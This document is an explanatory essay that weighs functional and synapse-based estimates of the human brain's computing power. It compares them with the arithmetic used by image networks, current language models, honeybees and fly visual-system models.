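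Human performance is a fixed standard, though. The value of g changes as we learn how far machines fall short of it. If a machine someday equals people at everything the visual cortex does, g will stay at 1, and any further change in the computing power the machine needs will be a decrease. Until then, an estimate can rise because a new test exposes a weakness in the machine, or fall because someone finds a method that needs less computation, but we learn nothing new about brains in either case.

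### Upper bounds without lower bounds

A better program can show that less computing is enough for the matched task, but no program can show that more is necessary. Carlsmith says this asymmetry applies throughout his report.

So even if g, s and the assumption about the other regions are right, a functional estimate is only an upper bound, and the brain's work could require far less computing.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a lower bound on the number of operations a task requires. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons to guarantee the right order. The proof works because sorting has an exact definition and we can count the orderings a program has to tell apart. Hernandez and Brown point out that deep learning has neither advantage, because networks look for approximate solutions and there is no comparable measure of how hard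 a problem is. To prove how many operations it takes to recognise a chair, someone would first have to define exactly which pictures show chairs.

The only obvious lower limit on the arithmetic comes from reading the picture. A program that uses all 150,000 values in an ordinary input must perform at least about that many operations, while ShuffleNet performs 140 million. The limit may be lower still, because the network with eye-like sampling loses little accuracy when it receives a thirteenth of the pixels. The minimum arithmetic needed to match AlexNet could therefore be anywhere from slightly less than ShuffleNet's to less than a thousandth of it.

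### Did evolution find the cheapest way to see?

Animals have relied on sight for hundreds of millions of years, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. An animal that could see equally well with half the neurons would need less food, so natural selection should have removed most of the waste. If the brain's way of seeing is close to the most efficient one, engineers may eventually run out of ways to reduce the computation vision needs, and functional estimates based on vision would stop falling.

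The argument has some force, but it supports a minimum number of neurons and amount of energy more than a minimum number of FLOP. Natural selection favours methods that need few cells and little energy. A computer might need hundreds of FLOP to imitate an operation that takes a neuron almost no energy, while exact multiplication, which a chip does in one step, is very hard for a brain. Even if evolution had found the best possible visual system made of neurons, a quite different method might need fewer FLOP on a chip.

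Evolution also worked under constraints that don't apply to engineers, several of which Carlsmith lists. The brain's components are slow and unreliable, and it has to grow from the inside, stay alive throughout, and fit in a skull. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify 10¹⁴ or more synapses one by one, so much of the wiring has to follow general rules or come from experience. Evolution also can't start from scratch. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that neurons signal with chemicals because much simpler organisms already did, and that animals seem to be stuck with it. Each constraint could make the brain's method need more computation than the best one available to a programmer.

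The similarities between networks and the visual cortex are limited evidence for a floor on the computation needed to recognise objects. Carlsmith describes a hypothesis from Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo (2016) that networks arranged in successive layers, including the visual system, have only a few efficient ways to learn this task. If evolution and engineering keep producing the same solution, perhaps no other solution needs much less computation. But the hypothesis covers only one family of designs, and it concerns what is easy to learn, which may differ from what takes little computation to run. Within that family, EfficientNet-B0 already matches ResNet-50 at recognising objects with a tenth of the arithmetic.

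If there is a floor on the computing a task needs, prices should fall more slowly as programs approach it. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score drops 75-fold per year at first and only 4.7-fold per year two years later, but this is weak evidence for a floor. The early profits they describe would produce the same pattern, and developers have less reason to keep improving a model once better ones are available. Evolution has had so long to improve human vision that it is hard to believe machines could match it with a millionth of the computing today's networks use. That argument does little to rule out a tenth or a hundredth, and savings of that size have already been achieved at fixed accuracy within a few years.

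## Does agreement with synapse-based estimates confirm the result?

Synapse-based estimates of the brain's computing power don't change when someone writes a better program, so they seem like a natural check on functional estimates. Several people have compared the two, found similar numbers and taken this as a sign that both are roughly right. The more easily the numbers could have differed, the stronger this evidence is.

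### The synapse-based range

In the report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith multiplies three inputs:

- Signals: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signal per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
- Arithmetic: 1 to 100 FLOP per signal.
- The brain: 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimators assumed 10 to 100 signals per second at each synapse. Carlsmith uses a lower rate mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. He cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss neurons that rarely fire.

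One FLOP per signal is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A hundred FLOP is enough to also model learning and the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds. The rise and fall takes 40 FLOP by Sarpeshkar's count.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Depending on the neuron model, this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith's allowance for learning also goes up to 10¹⁷. He doesn't add the three ranges together, because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. He calls his low and high choices "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from one FLOP per signal and noticed that a hundredfold margin would cover many of the complications he had read about, which is why the three ranges match so closely.

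Other reasonable assumptions give much higher totals. A program that has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and it used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ therefore depends on Carlsmith's judgement about how much detail a model needs.

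### The functional estimates beside it

| Estimate | Basis | Whole brain, per second | Unit | Compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina | 10¹³ | Operations | At the lower end |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | Additions | Partly below |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina | 10¹⁴ | Instructions | Inside |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Locating sounds | 10¹⁴ | Calculations | Inside |
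| Kurzweil, 2005 | Cerebellum simulation | 10¹⁵ | Calculations | Inside |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | Pattern recognisers | 10¹⁴ | Calculations | Inside |
| Drexler, 2019 | Transcribing speech | 10¹² | FLOP | Below |
| Drexler, 2019 | Translation | 10¹³ | FLOP | At the lower end |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Moravec's retina figure, scaled five ways | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | Calculations | Partly below |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Salamander retina network | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | FLOP | Partly above |
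| Carlsmith, 2020 | Recurrent retina network | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | FLOP | Touches the upper end |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image classifier, three cases | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | FLOP | Almost the same |
| Zarncke, 2020s | Image classifier and V1 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | FLOP | Inside |

Only Drexler's estimate from speech lies entirely outside the range.

### Who has seen agreement?

Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's speed with an estimate of its memory. He had calculated the speed from the retina as 100 million MIPS. For the memory, he assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that each stores about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes. Computers had had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS for decades, and the brain appeared to have the same ratio, so he wrote that the two estimates agreed.

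But bytes and instructions per second measure different things. The numbers match only if a brain, like those computers, takes about one second to run through its memory once. Moravec explained that computers had this ratio of memory to speed because people want machines that respond on a human timescale. He also listed machines with very different ratios, such as audio processors and time-lapse cameras. Chips now used to run AI have a different ratio too. By Carlsmith's figures, holding 10¹⁴ bytes would take about 3,000 V100 processors, which together would have some 3,000 times the speed Moravec estimated for the brain.

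In the 1998 discussion that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg wrote that estimates of the brain's capacity "appear to be fairly robust". But his count of signals in the cortex in the same comment came to 100 times Moravec's total, so he must have meant that the estimates agree to within a few powers of ten.

Ten years later, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its structure in software at a chosen level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a review of published estimates, gives their totals as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels that workshop participants found most plausible. None of these falls within Carlsmith's range, so whether functional estimates agree with estimates from the brain's cells depends on which cell-level estimate one picks.

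Merkle used three methods in his 1989 article. The retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second, and counting synapses gave 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. The third method started from the energy needed to send a spike along a fibre and gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. The last two results differ by about a factor of five, but both are counts of signals at synapses. If each synapse operation is worth one addition, the retina figure is 20 to 2,000 times lower than the energy figure, and the gap is 100 times wider if each is worth 100 additions.

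Bostrom made a synapse-based estimate in 1998, the same year as Moravec's paper. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1,000 times Moravec's total. With one signal per second instead of 100, the product would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵, only 25 times Moravec's total. Bostrom also counted each bit as an operation, which has no obvious equivalent in FLOP.

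Kurzweil's synapse-based figures are well above his functional ones. In a 1999 book he multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. His 2005 book has the functional estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, but allows up to 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, assuming 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse. Kurzweil could reasonably say that copying a person takes more computing than matching human abilities, but then the two kinds of estimate are of different quantities, and neither can confirm the other.

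### How easily could the estimates have missed?

Agreement between the estimates is good evidence if they would probably have disagreed had one of them been wrong. The functional estimates in the table span eight powers of ten, from 10¹² to 10²⁰, and the synapse-based range covers four of those. A figure picked at random from that span, with each power of ten equally likely, would fall inside the synapse-based range half the time.

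Wide estimates are even less likely to miss the synapse-based range. Any estimate between 10¹² and 10²⁰ that spans three powers of ten, such as 10¹² to 10¹⁵, must at least touch it.

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that you start out 50 per cent confident that the synapse-based range is right. Suppose also that a functional estimate has an 80 per cent chance of landing inside the range if the range is right, and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. One estimate inside the range should raise your confidence to 62 per cent. Thirteen would raise it to 99.8 per cent if their errors were unrelated.

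The errors in the table's thirteen estimates are not independent. Six of the estimates start from the retina, and three of those use Moravec's figure of a billion calculations per second. If the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain, all six could be wrong for the same reason.

People also tend to discount estimates that fall outside the range. Carlsmith gives little weight to the retina networks, whose totals go up to 10²⁰, because they may use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. That is a good reason, but it means a high functional estimate would hardly have counted against the range.

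### What the two methods share

Some functional estimates use the same counts as the synapse-based one. When an estimator scales up from a region by synapses, the two sums are:

functional estimate = machine FLOP/s × brain synapses ÷ region synapses

synapse-based estimate = brain synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal

The number of synapses in the brain appears in both. If the true number is a tenth of what the estimator assumed, both totals fall tenfold and agree exactly as well as before. Dividing both by the brain's synapses leaves a better comparison, the FLOP/s needed for each synapse. Carlsmith's synapse-based inputs allow between 0.1 and 100. With Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, the retina estimates give:

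- Moravec's programs: 10⁹ ÷ 10⁹ = 1 calculation per second.
- The salamander network: 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 10,000 FLOP/s.
- The recurrent network: 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 100,000 FLOP/s.

Moravec's figure is well within the upper limit, but the networks exceed it by factors of 100 and 1,000. This comparison is evidence about the arithmetic per synapse, though it is only as reliable as Sarpeshkar's synapse count, which is doubtful.

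Many estimates also depend on the number of neurons in the brain. Merkle's retina estimate and Kurzweil's cerebellum estimate both use it to scale up to the whole brain, and researchers often calculate the number of synapses by multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron. This shared input matters less now that the neuron count is fairly accurate. Moravec's 1998 estimate doesn't use the neuron count because he scaled by volume.

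A method from AI Impacts is in effect another synapse-based estimate rather than a third, separate check. It starts from a standard test of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network. In eight supercomputers, AI Impacts found 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power for every link the machine could follow per second. If the brain follows between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second, the same ratio gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That number of links is AI Impacts' estimate of the signals crossing synapses, so the method amounts to assuming 500 to 600 FLOP per signal instead of 1 to 100.

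Estimators usually knew the synapse-based answer before they made a functional estimate. Kurzweil had published his count of 2 × 10¹⁶ six years before the functional estimates in his 2005 book. In his report, Carlsmith works out the synapse-based range first and then chooses values of g and s for the image classifier. His three cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, almost exactly the range he already had. Nothing suggests that he chose the values to match, but if they had given 10²², he would probably have rechecked them.

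### Where agreement still counts

The computing that a machine needs does not depend on anyone's beliefs about synapses. When Tan and Le measured EfficientNet's arithmetic, they were trying to label pictures with little computation, and the size of the brain had no bearing on the result. Recognising pictures about as accurately as a practised person took about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but it might have taken 10¹⁶. In that case, giving the task even a generous 1 per cent of the brain would have put the total at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

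A low figure from this kind of evidence is more informative than a high one, because a high figure could just mean that the program is wasteful. That fits Carlsmith's limited use of the image classifiers, as weak evidence that his synapse-based range isn't much too low.

Drexler's comparisons, which cover several tasks, support a similar conclusion. Besides speech and translation, he considered Inception, Google's image-recognition network. He reports that in every comparison his petaflop machine had between 10 and 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A bad guess about how much cortex speech uses would not affect the comparison for vision. If the brain needed well over 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Drexler's estimates for every task would have to be far too low.

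That could happen, since Drexler guessed all the shares himself and treated every machine as equal to a person. But allowing for better performance doesn't obviously overturn his conclusion. Using Whisper's computing raises the speech estimate to about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a hundredfold allowance for translation raises the translation estimate to about 10¹⁵. The agreement among the tasks is therefore decent evidence that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is roughly enough for work of this kind, but it gives little evidence about whether the brain's other work takes proportionately more.

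### How Carlsmith weighs the methods

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the synapse-based range, partly because several of the experts he consulted found it reasonable, though others were more sceptical. He gives less weight to functional estimates because he doubts how well we understand what the visual cortex does, how typical the retina is of the brain, and how much computing it would take to fully match either. He gives the high estimates from network models of the retina even less weight than those from the visual cortex.

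Carlsmith also considers a physical limit, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. On 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Most of the specialists he asked thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP per second than that. He finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive, since a computation doesn't strictly have to erase anything. He puts little weight on comparisons of how fast brains and computers move data, because he had not checked them.

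Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the more than 30 experts he consulted were not a representative sample.

In an appendix, he gives more specific probabilities for the narrower question of how much computing power it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, all playing roughly their biological roles.

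| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

So even for this kind of model, which suits the synapse-based method best, Carlsmith sees a 40 per cent chance that the answer lies outside 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The middle of his distribution is slightly above 10¹⁵. He also suspects that modelling every neuron is unnecessary, so a system that used other methods might well need less computing power.

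### How others have used or disputed the figure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain's computing power far higher, at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a later Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI forecasts. They thought it 80 per cent likely that a machine able to do nearly all valuable human work would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that, in either direction. Even the bottom of that range, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, is ten times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. The difference affects their forecast because they multiply the computing needed by its price to judge whether such a machine could work for less than $25 an hour.

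*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. Those firing rates are the fastest a neuron can reach, and neurons fire far less often on average. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. The disagreement is mostly about whether to use a neuron's maximum firing rate or its average.

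Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain still span a much wider range. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from Sandberg and Bostrom's study. For its own calculations, it counts the operations in a simple simulation and in a moderately complex one that splits each neuron into five compartments. The more complex simulation is meant to capture the calculations that dendrites may perform, for which the report cites Carlsmith.

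Other authors need a number for the brain only to express computing power in familiar terms. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the human benchmark. It forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a personality, partly by estimating how many systems the world's chips could run.

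*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) instead uses 10¹⁶, the middle of a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from earlier literature. Sharma writes that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". These authors adopt a figure without testing it, so their rough agreement with Carlsmith adds no evidence that he is right.

The choice of estimate for one brain greatly changes how many brains a given amount of computing equals. Sharma calculates that if humanity spent all its present energy on AI computing, it could run 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, equal to two billion brains. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the same computing would equal 20 billion brains. With 10²¹, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, it would equal 20,000.

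## What have machines with that much computing power turned out to do?

If 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, a machine that fast should be able to do what people do, given the right software. Such machines have been on sale for years, so we can check the estimates against what the machines have done.

### When the hardware arrived

The V100, Carlsmith's example of a processor with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, cost about $10,000 in 2020, but cheaper processors with about that much computing power already existed. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s new Titan V chip targets desktop-based AI development* (2017) reports that the Titan V, a graphics card for desktop computers, launched in December 2017 at $2,999. NVIDIA, its maker, rates it at 110 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, followed in September 2018 at $999, according to AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti & RTX 2080 Founders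 Edition Review*. Tübingen ML Cloud's specifications table, *Rtx 2080 ti*, lists its peak as 107.6 trillion FLOP/s.

Moravec had expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030. The card reached that level 12 years early, although it was only one part of a computer.

However, the card reaches 10¹⁴ only when it multiplies grids of 16-bit numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Its peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 13.4 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth as much. Moravec counted general instructions, including fetching and comparing, so by his measure the card was probably nearer to 10¹³. That still beats his earlier forecast of 10¹³ in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030.

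### What can the arrival test?

Nobody in 2018 or 2020 could make one of these processors do everything a person does. This doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes the right software. Such a claim is hard to refute, because its defender can always attribute a failure to the software.

Success is stronger evidence than failure. If a program matches people at a task using 10¹³ FLOP/s, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more than enough for that task. Lasting failure is also some evidence, because the longer people search for the software without finding it, the less likely it is to exist. But machines have had a great deal of success since 2018, especially with language.

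### The arithmetic in a current language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the Chinese company's largest model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 blocks called experts. The model selects only 16 experts for each token, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone has been able to download it since November. Its speed is 77 tokens per second, as measured in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

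- One token: 2 × 104 billion = 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- One second: 2.1 × 10¹¹ × 77 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

This is about a sixth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a sixtieth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A version running two to three times as fast would use up to about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The sum leaves out the work of comparing each new token with all the previous ones, which happens in 24 of the model's 93 layers. These comparisons add little arithmetic for short texts, but at about a million tokens, the most the model accepts, they could take several times as much as everything else.

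Moonshot charges users $10 per million tokens of output, so an hour of writing at 77 tokens per second costs about $2.80. An hour at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 480 tokens per second, would cost about $17.

### Shared chips and long answers

An ordinary machine with only 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would have too little memory to run this model. At four bits each, the model's parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes. An RTX 2080 Ti has 11 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 127 cards, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. One conversation would use about a thousandth of that peak.

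Reading the memory is slow, too. The active parameters come to 52 gigabytes per token, and the card reads 616 gigabytes per second, enough for only 12 tokens per second. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that each read of the parameters serves several people. The figure of 1.6 × 10¹³ is one user's share of the arithmetic, and the machine doing that arithmetic is far more powerful. A functional estimate should use the share, because it is meant to measure how much arithmetic a task takes, but anyone who wants to buy a machine needs the figure for the whole machine.

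Long reasoning also complicates the calculation, because a model that uses few operations per second can still use a great many in total if it runs for a long time or in many copies at once. The model may write out pages of working before it answers, and it produced 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Generating those 150 million tokens took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or almost nine hours on a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

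Dividing the total arithmetic by the time a person would take gives a fairer comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tasks on those tests cost $2.11 on average. Input tokens, at $2 per million, have the lowest price of any tokens that need fresh processing, so this pays for at most about a million tokens, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If a person would need four hours for the task, the model used the equivalent of at most 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a person would need only five minutes, the limit is 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

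### What such models can and can't do

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best models available. In October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, which covers physics problems, programming, office work and long documents. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Models of this class answer advanced science questions better than specialists. The original Kimi K3 scored 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test on which people with doctorates in the subject get about 70 per cent. These models also do much programming and professional writing at expert level, and faster than any expert.

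These machines are much worse at work that needs a body. No robot can yet walk into an unfamiliar home and cook, tidy up and mend things as reliably as an ordinary adult. In one of Moonshot's own demonstrations, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking from a model of the body with 402 muscle components, designed the controller, ran experiments and revised it through 167 rounds of work. This is specialist engineering, but the simulated person walked for only 11.2 seconds, while a small child can walk for longer without being able to explain how.

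The models also learn poorly from experience. Their parameters stay fixed while people use them, so whatever a model learns during a job has to fit in the text it can work with at one time, about 1,500 pages. It can save notes for later, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. The models are still weak at counting objects in a picture.

These failures don't show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little, because the model uses far less than that in a short conversation. A robot may also fail for lack of training data, touch sensors or good hands. The models' successes are more informative because they include reasoning and planning, and earlier estimators had no machine that could do these and be measured. If that work takes up a tenth of the brain and the model does it as well as a person, the whole brain's computing power comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The tenth is a guess,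 like most values of s.

### Honeybees and an image network

Small animals allow a narrower test. Moravec ranked robots beside insects by computing power, but nobody gave the two the same task. Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, came closer to doing so in *how does bee learning compare with machine learning* (2021), which compares honeybees with a network that learns to sort pictures from one example of each kind.

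The bees' results come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004). A bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture, and then chose among four others, each with a tube beside it. The tube by the matching picture led to sugar water. After three days of practice with identical pictures, the bees had to choose a different picture of the same kind as the sample. The kinds were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

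The network, by Lee and colleagues (2019), chose among five categories instead of four and was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Shor estimates that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five choices. The computing compares as follows:

- The bee's brain: a million neurons and a billion synapses, with Carlsmith's middle values, give 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- The bee's choice: a third of the brain for five seconds takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
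- The network's choice: 2 × 10⁷ FLOP.

On these figures, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computing and does slightly worse. But the five seconds is a guess, and the full range of Carlsmith's inputs gives the bee's brain about 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

The network's figure also looks too low. Shor got it by scaling down the figure for ResNet-18, which shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width in the first few layers. Lee and colleagues' network starts with the picture at full size and has more filters in its later layers. Counting the operations layer by layer gives about 10⁹ FLOP, which reduces the gap from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold.

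Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that the comparison favours the network. Bees also use their eyes to judge depth and movement, and a bee might recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that allowing for this would shrink the gap by a factor of about 50. Applying that factor to the corrected figure would put the bee slightly ahead. The bees' 60 per cent also may not reflect their skill at sorting, since they did no better when the pictures were identical. Shor suspects that the pictures looked too small to them, equivalent to about 20 by 20 pixels.

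The task may need far less than a third of the bee's brain. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a later model of that brain in which very few neurons can recognise complex patterns, because the bee's flight movements produce clearer signals.

So the comparison is compatible with equal computing power giving roughly equal ability, but it could hardly have ruled that out. It also doesn't account for differences in training. The network had trained on many labelled pictures beforehand, while each bee learned the rules of the maze in about 80 rewarded visits.

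### The fly's visual system

Researchers can build a network from the fruit fly's own wiring. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, in a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram fixed which cells connect and how many synapses they share, and training set only 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds.

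Researchers trained 50 versions of a model of the fly's visual system to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without showing them any recordings from real neurons. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds to light or to dark, and identified the fly's known motion detectors.

The network has 1.5 million connections and updates 50 times a second. If each connection takes one multiplication and one addition per update, the network needs 1.5 million × 2 × 50, or about 1.5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A small added network, the decoder, turns its activity into a map of motion and needs about 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, several times as much as the fly circuit itself.

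*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same task. The table gives the networks' errors and their total computing, calculated by assuming that every weight is used at each of 961 positions, 50 times a second.

| Network | FLOP/s | Error | Improvement on predicting no motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring and decoder | 9 × 10⁸ | 1,133 | 6% |
| Small convolutional | 8 × 10⁸ | 1,099 | 9% |
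| Medium convolutional | 5 × 10⁹ | 1,041 | 14% |
| Large convolutional | 10¹¹ | 1,029 | 15% |

The network with the fly's wiring and the small network did about equally well with about the same amount of computing. The fly network may have trained on some of the test scenes, which should have given it an unfair advantage. But it took about twice as large a disturbance to the picture to reverse the fly network's estimate of the direction of motion as to reverse the small network's. So two networks with equal computing and similar scores can still differ in how easily they go wrong.

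Neither kind of network behaved entirely like a fly. Real flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark ramps, as though it were moving. None of the 50 fly networks or the convolutional networks reproduced this response for both versions of the pattern. Having the fly's wiring was not enough, perhaps because the networks were trained to measure motion accurately and the fly's response is a mistake.

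A model of the whole fly brain gives a stronger reason to doubt that equal computing power means equal ability. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) sent pictures through a model of the eye and then through the brain's wiring, adjusting only the strength of existing connections and each neuron's threshold. The model distinguished blue circles from yellow ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy in distinguishing circles from stars was only 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they rewired the neurons at random, keeping each neuron's number of outgoing connections, accuracy on circles and stars rose to 70 per cent.

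The rewired brain does about the same amount of arithmetic, so the difference comes from how its connections are arranged. Random wiring uses many more long connections, which carry signals across the brain quickly. A fly has to grow those fibres and supply them with energy, but a programmer can connect any two units without doing either.

The fly model uses at most about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per picture, based on 54.5 million synapses and three steps. ShuffleNet uses about as much to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories, and is more accurate than AlexNet. The comparison suggests that the number of operations a network uses is a poor guide to what it can do. It isn't a fair measure of a living fly, whose neurons do things this simple model leaves out.
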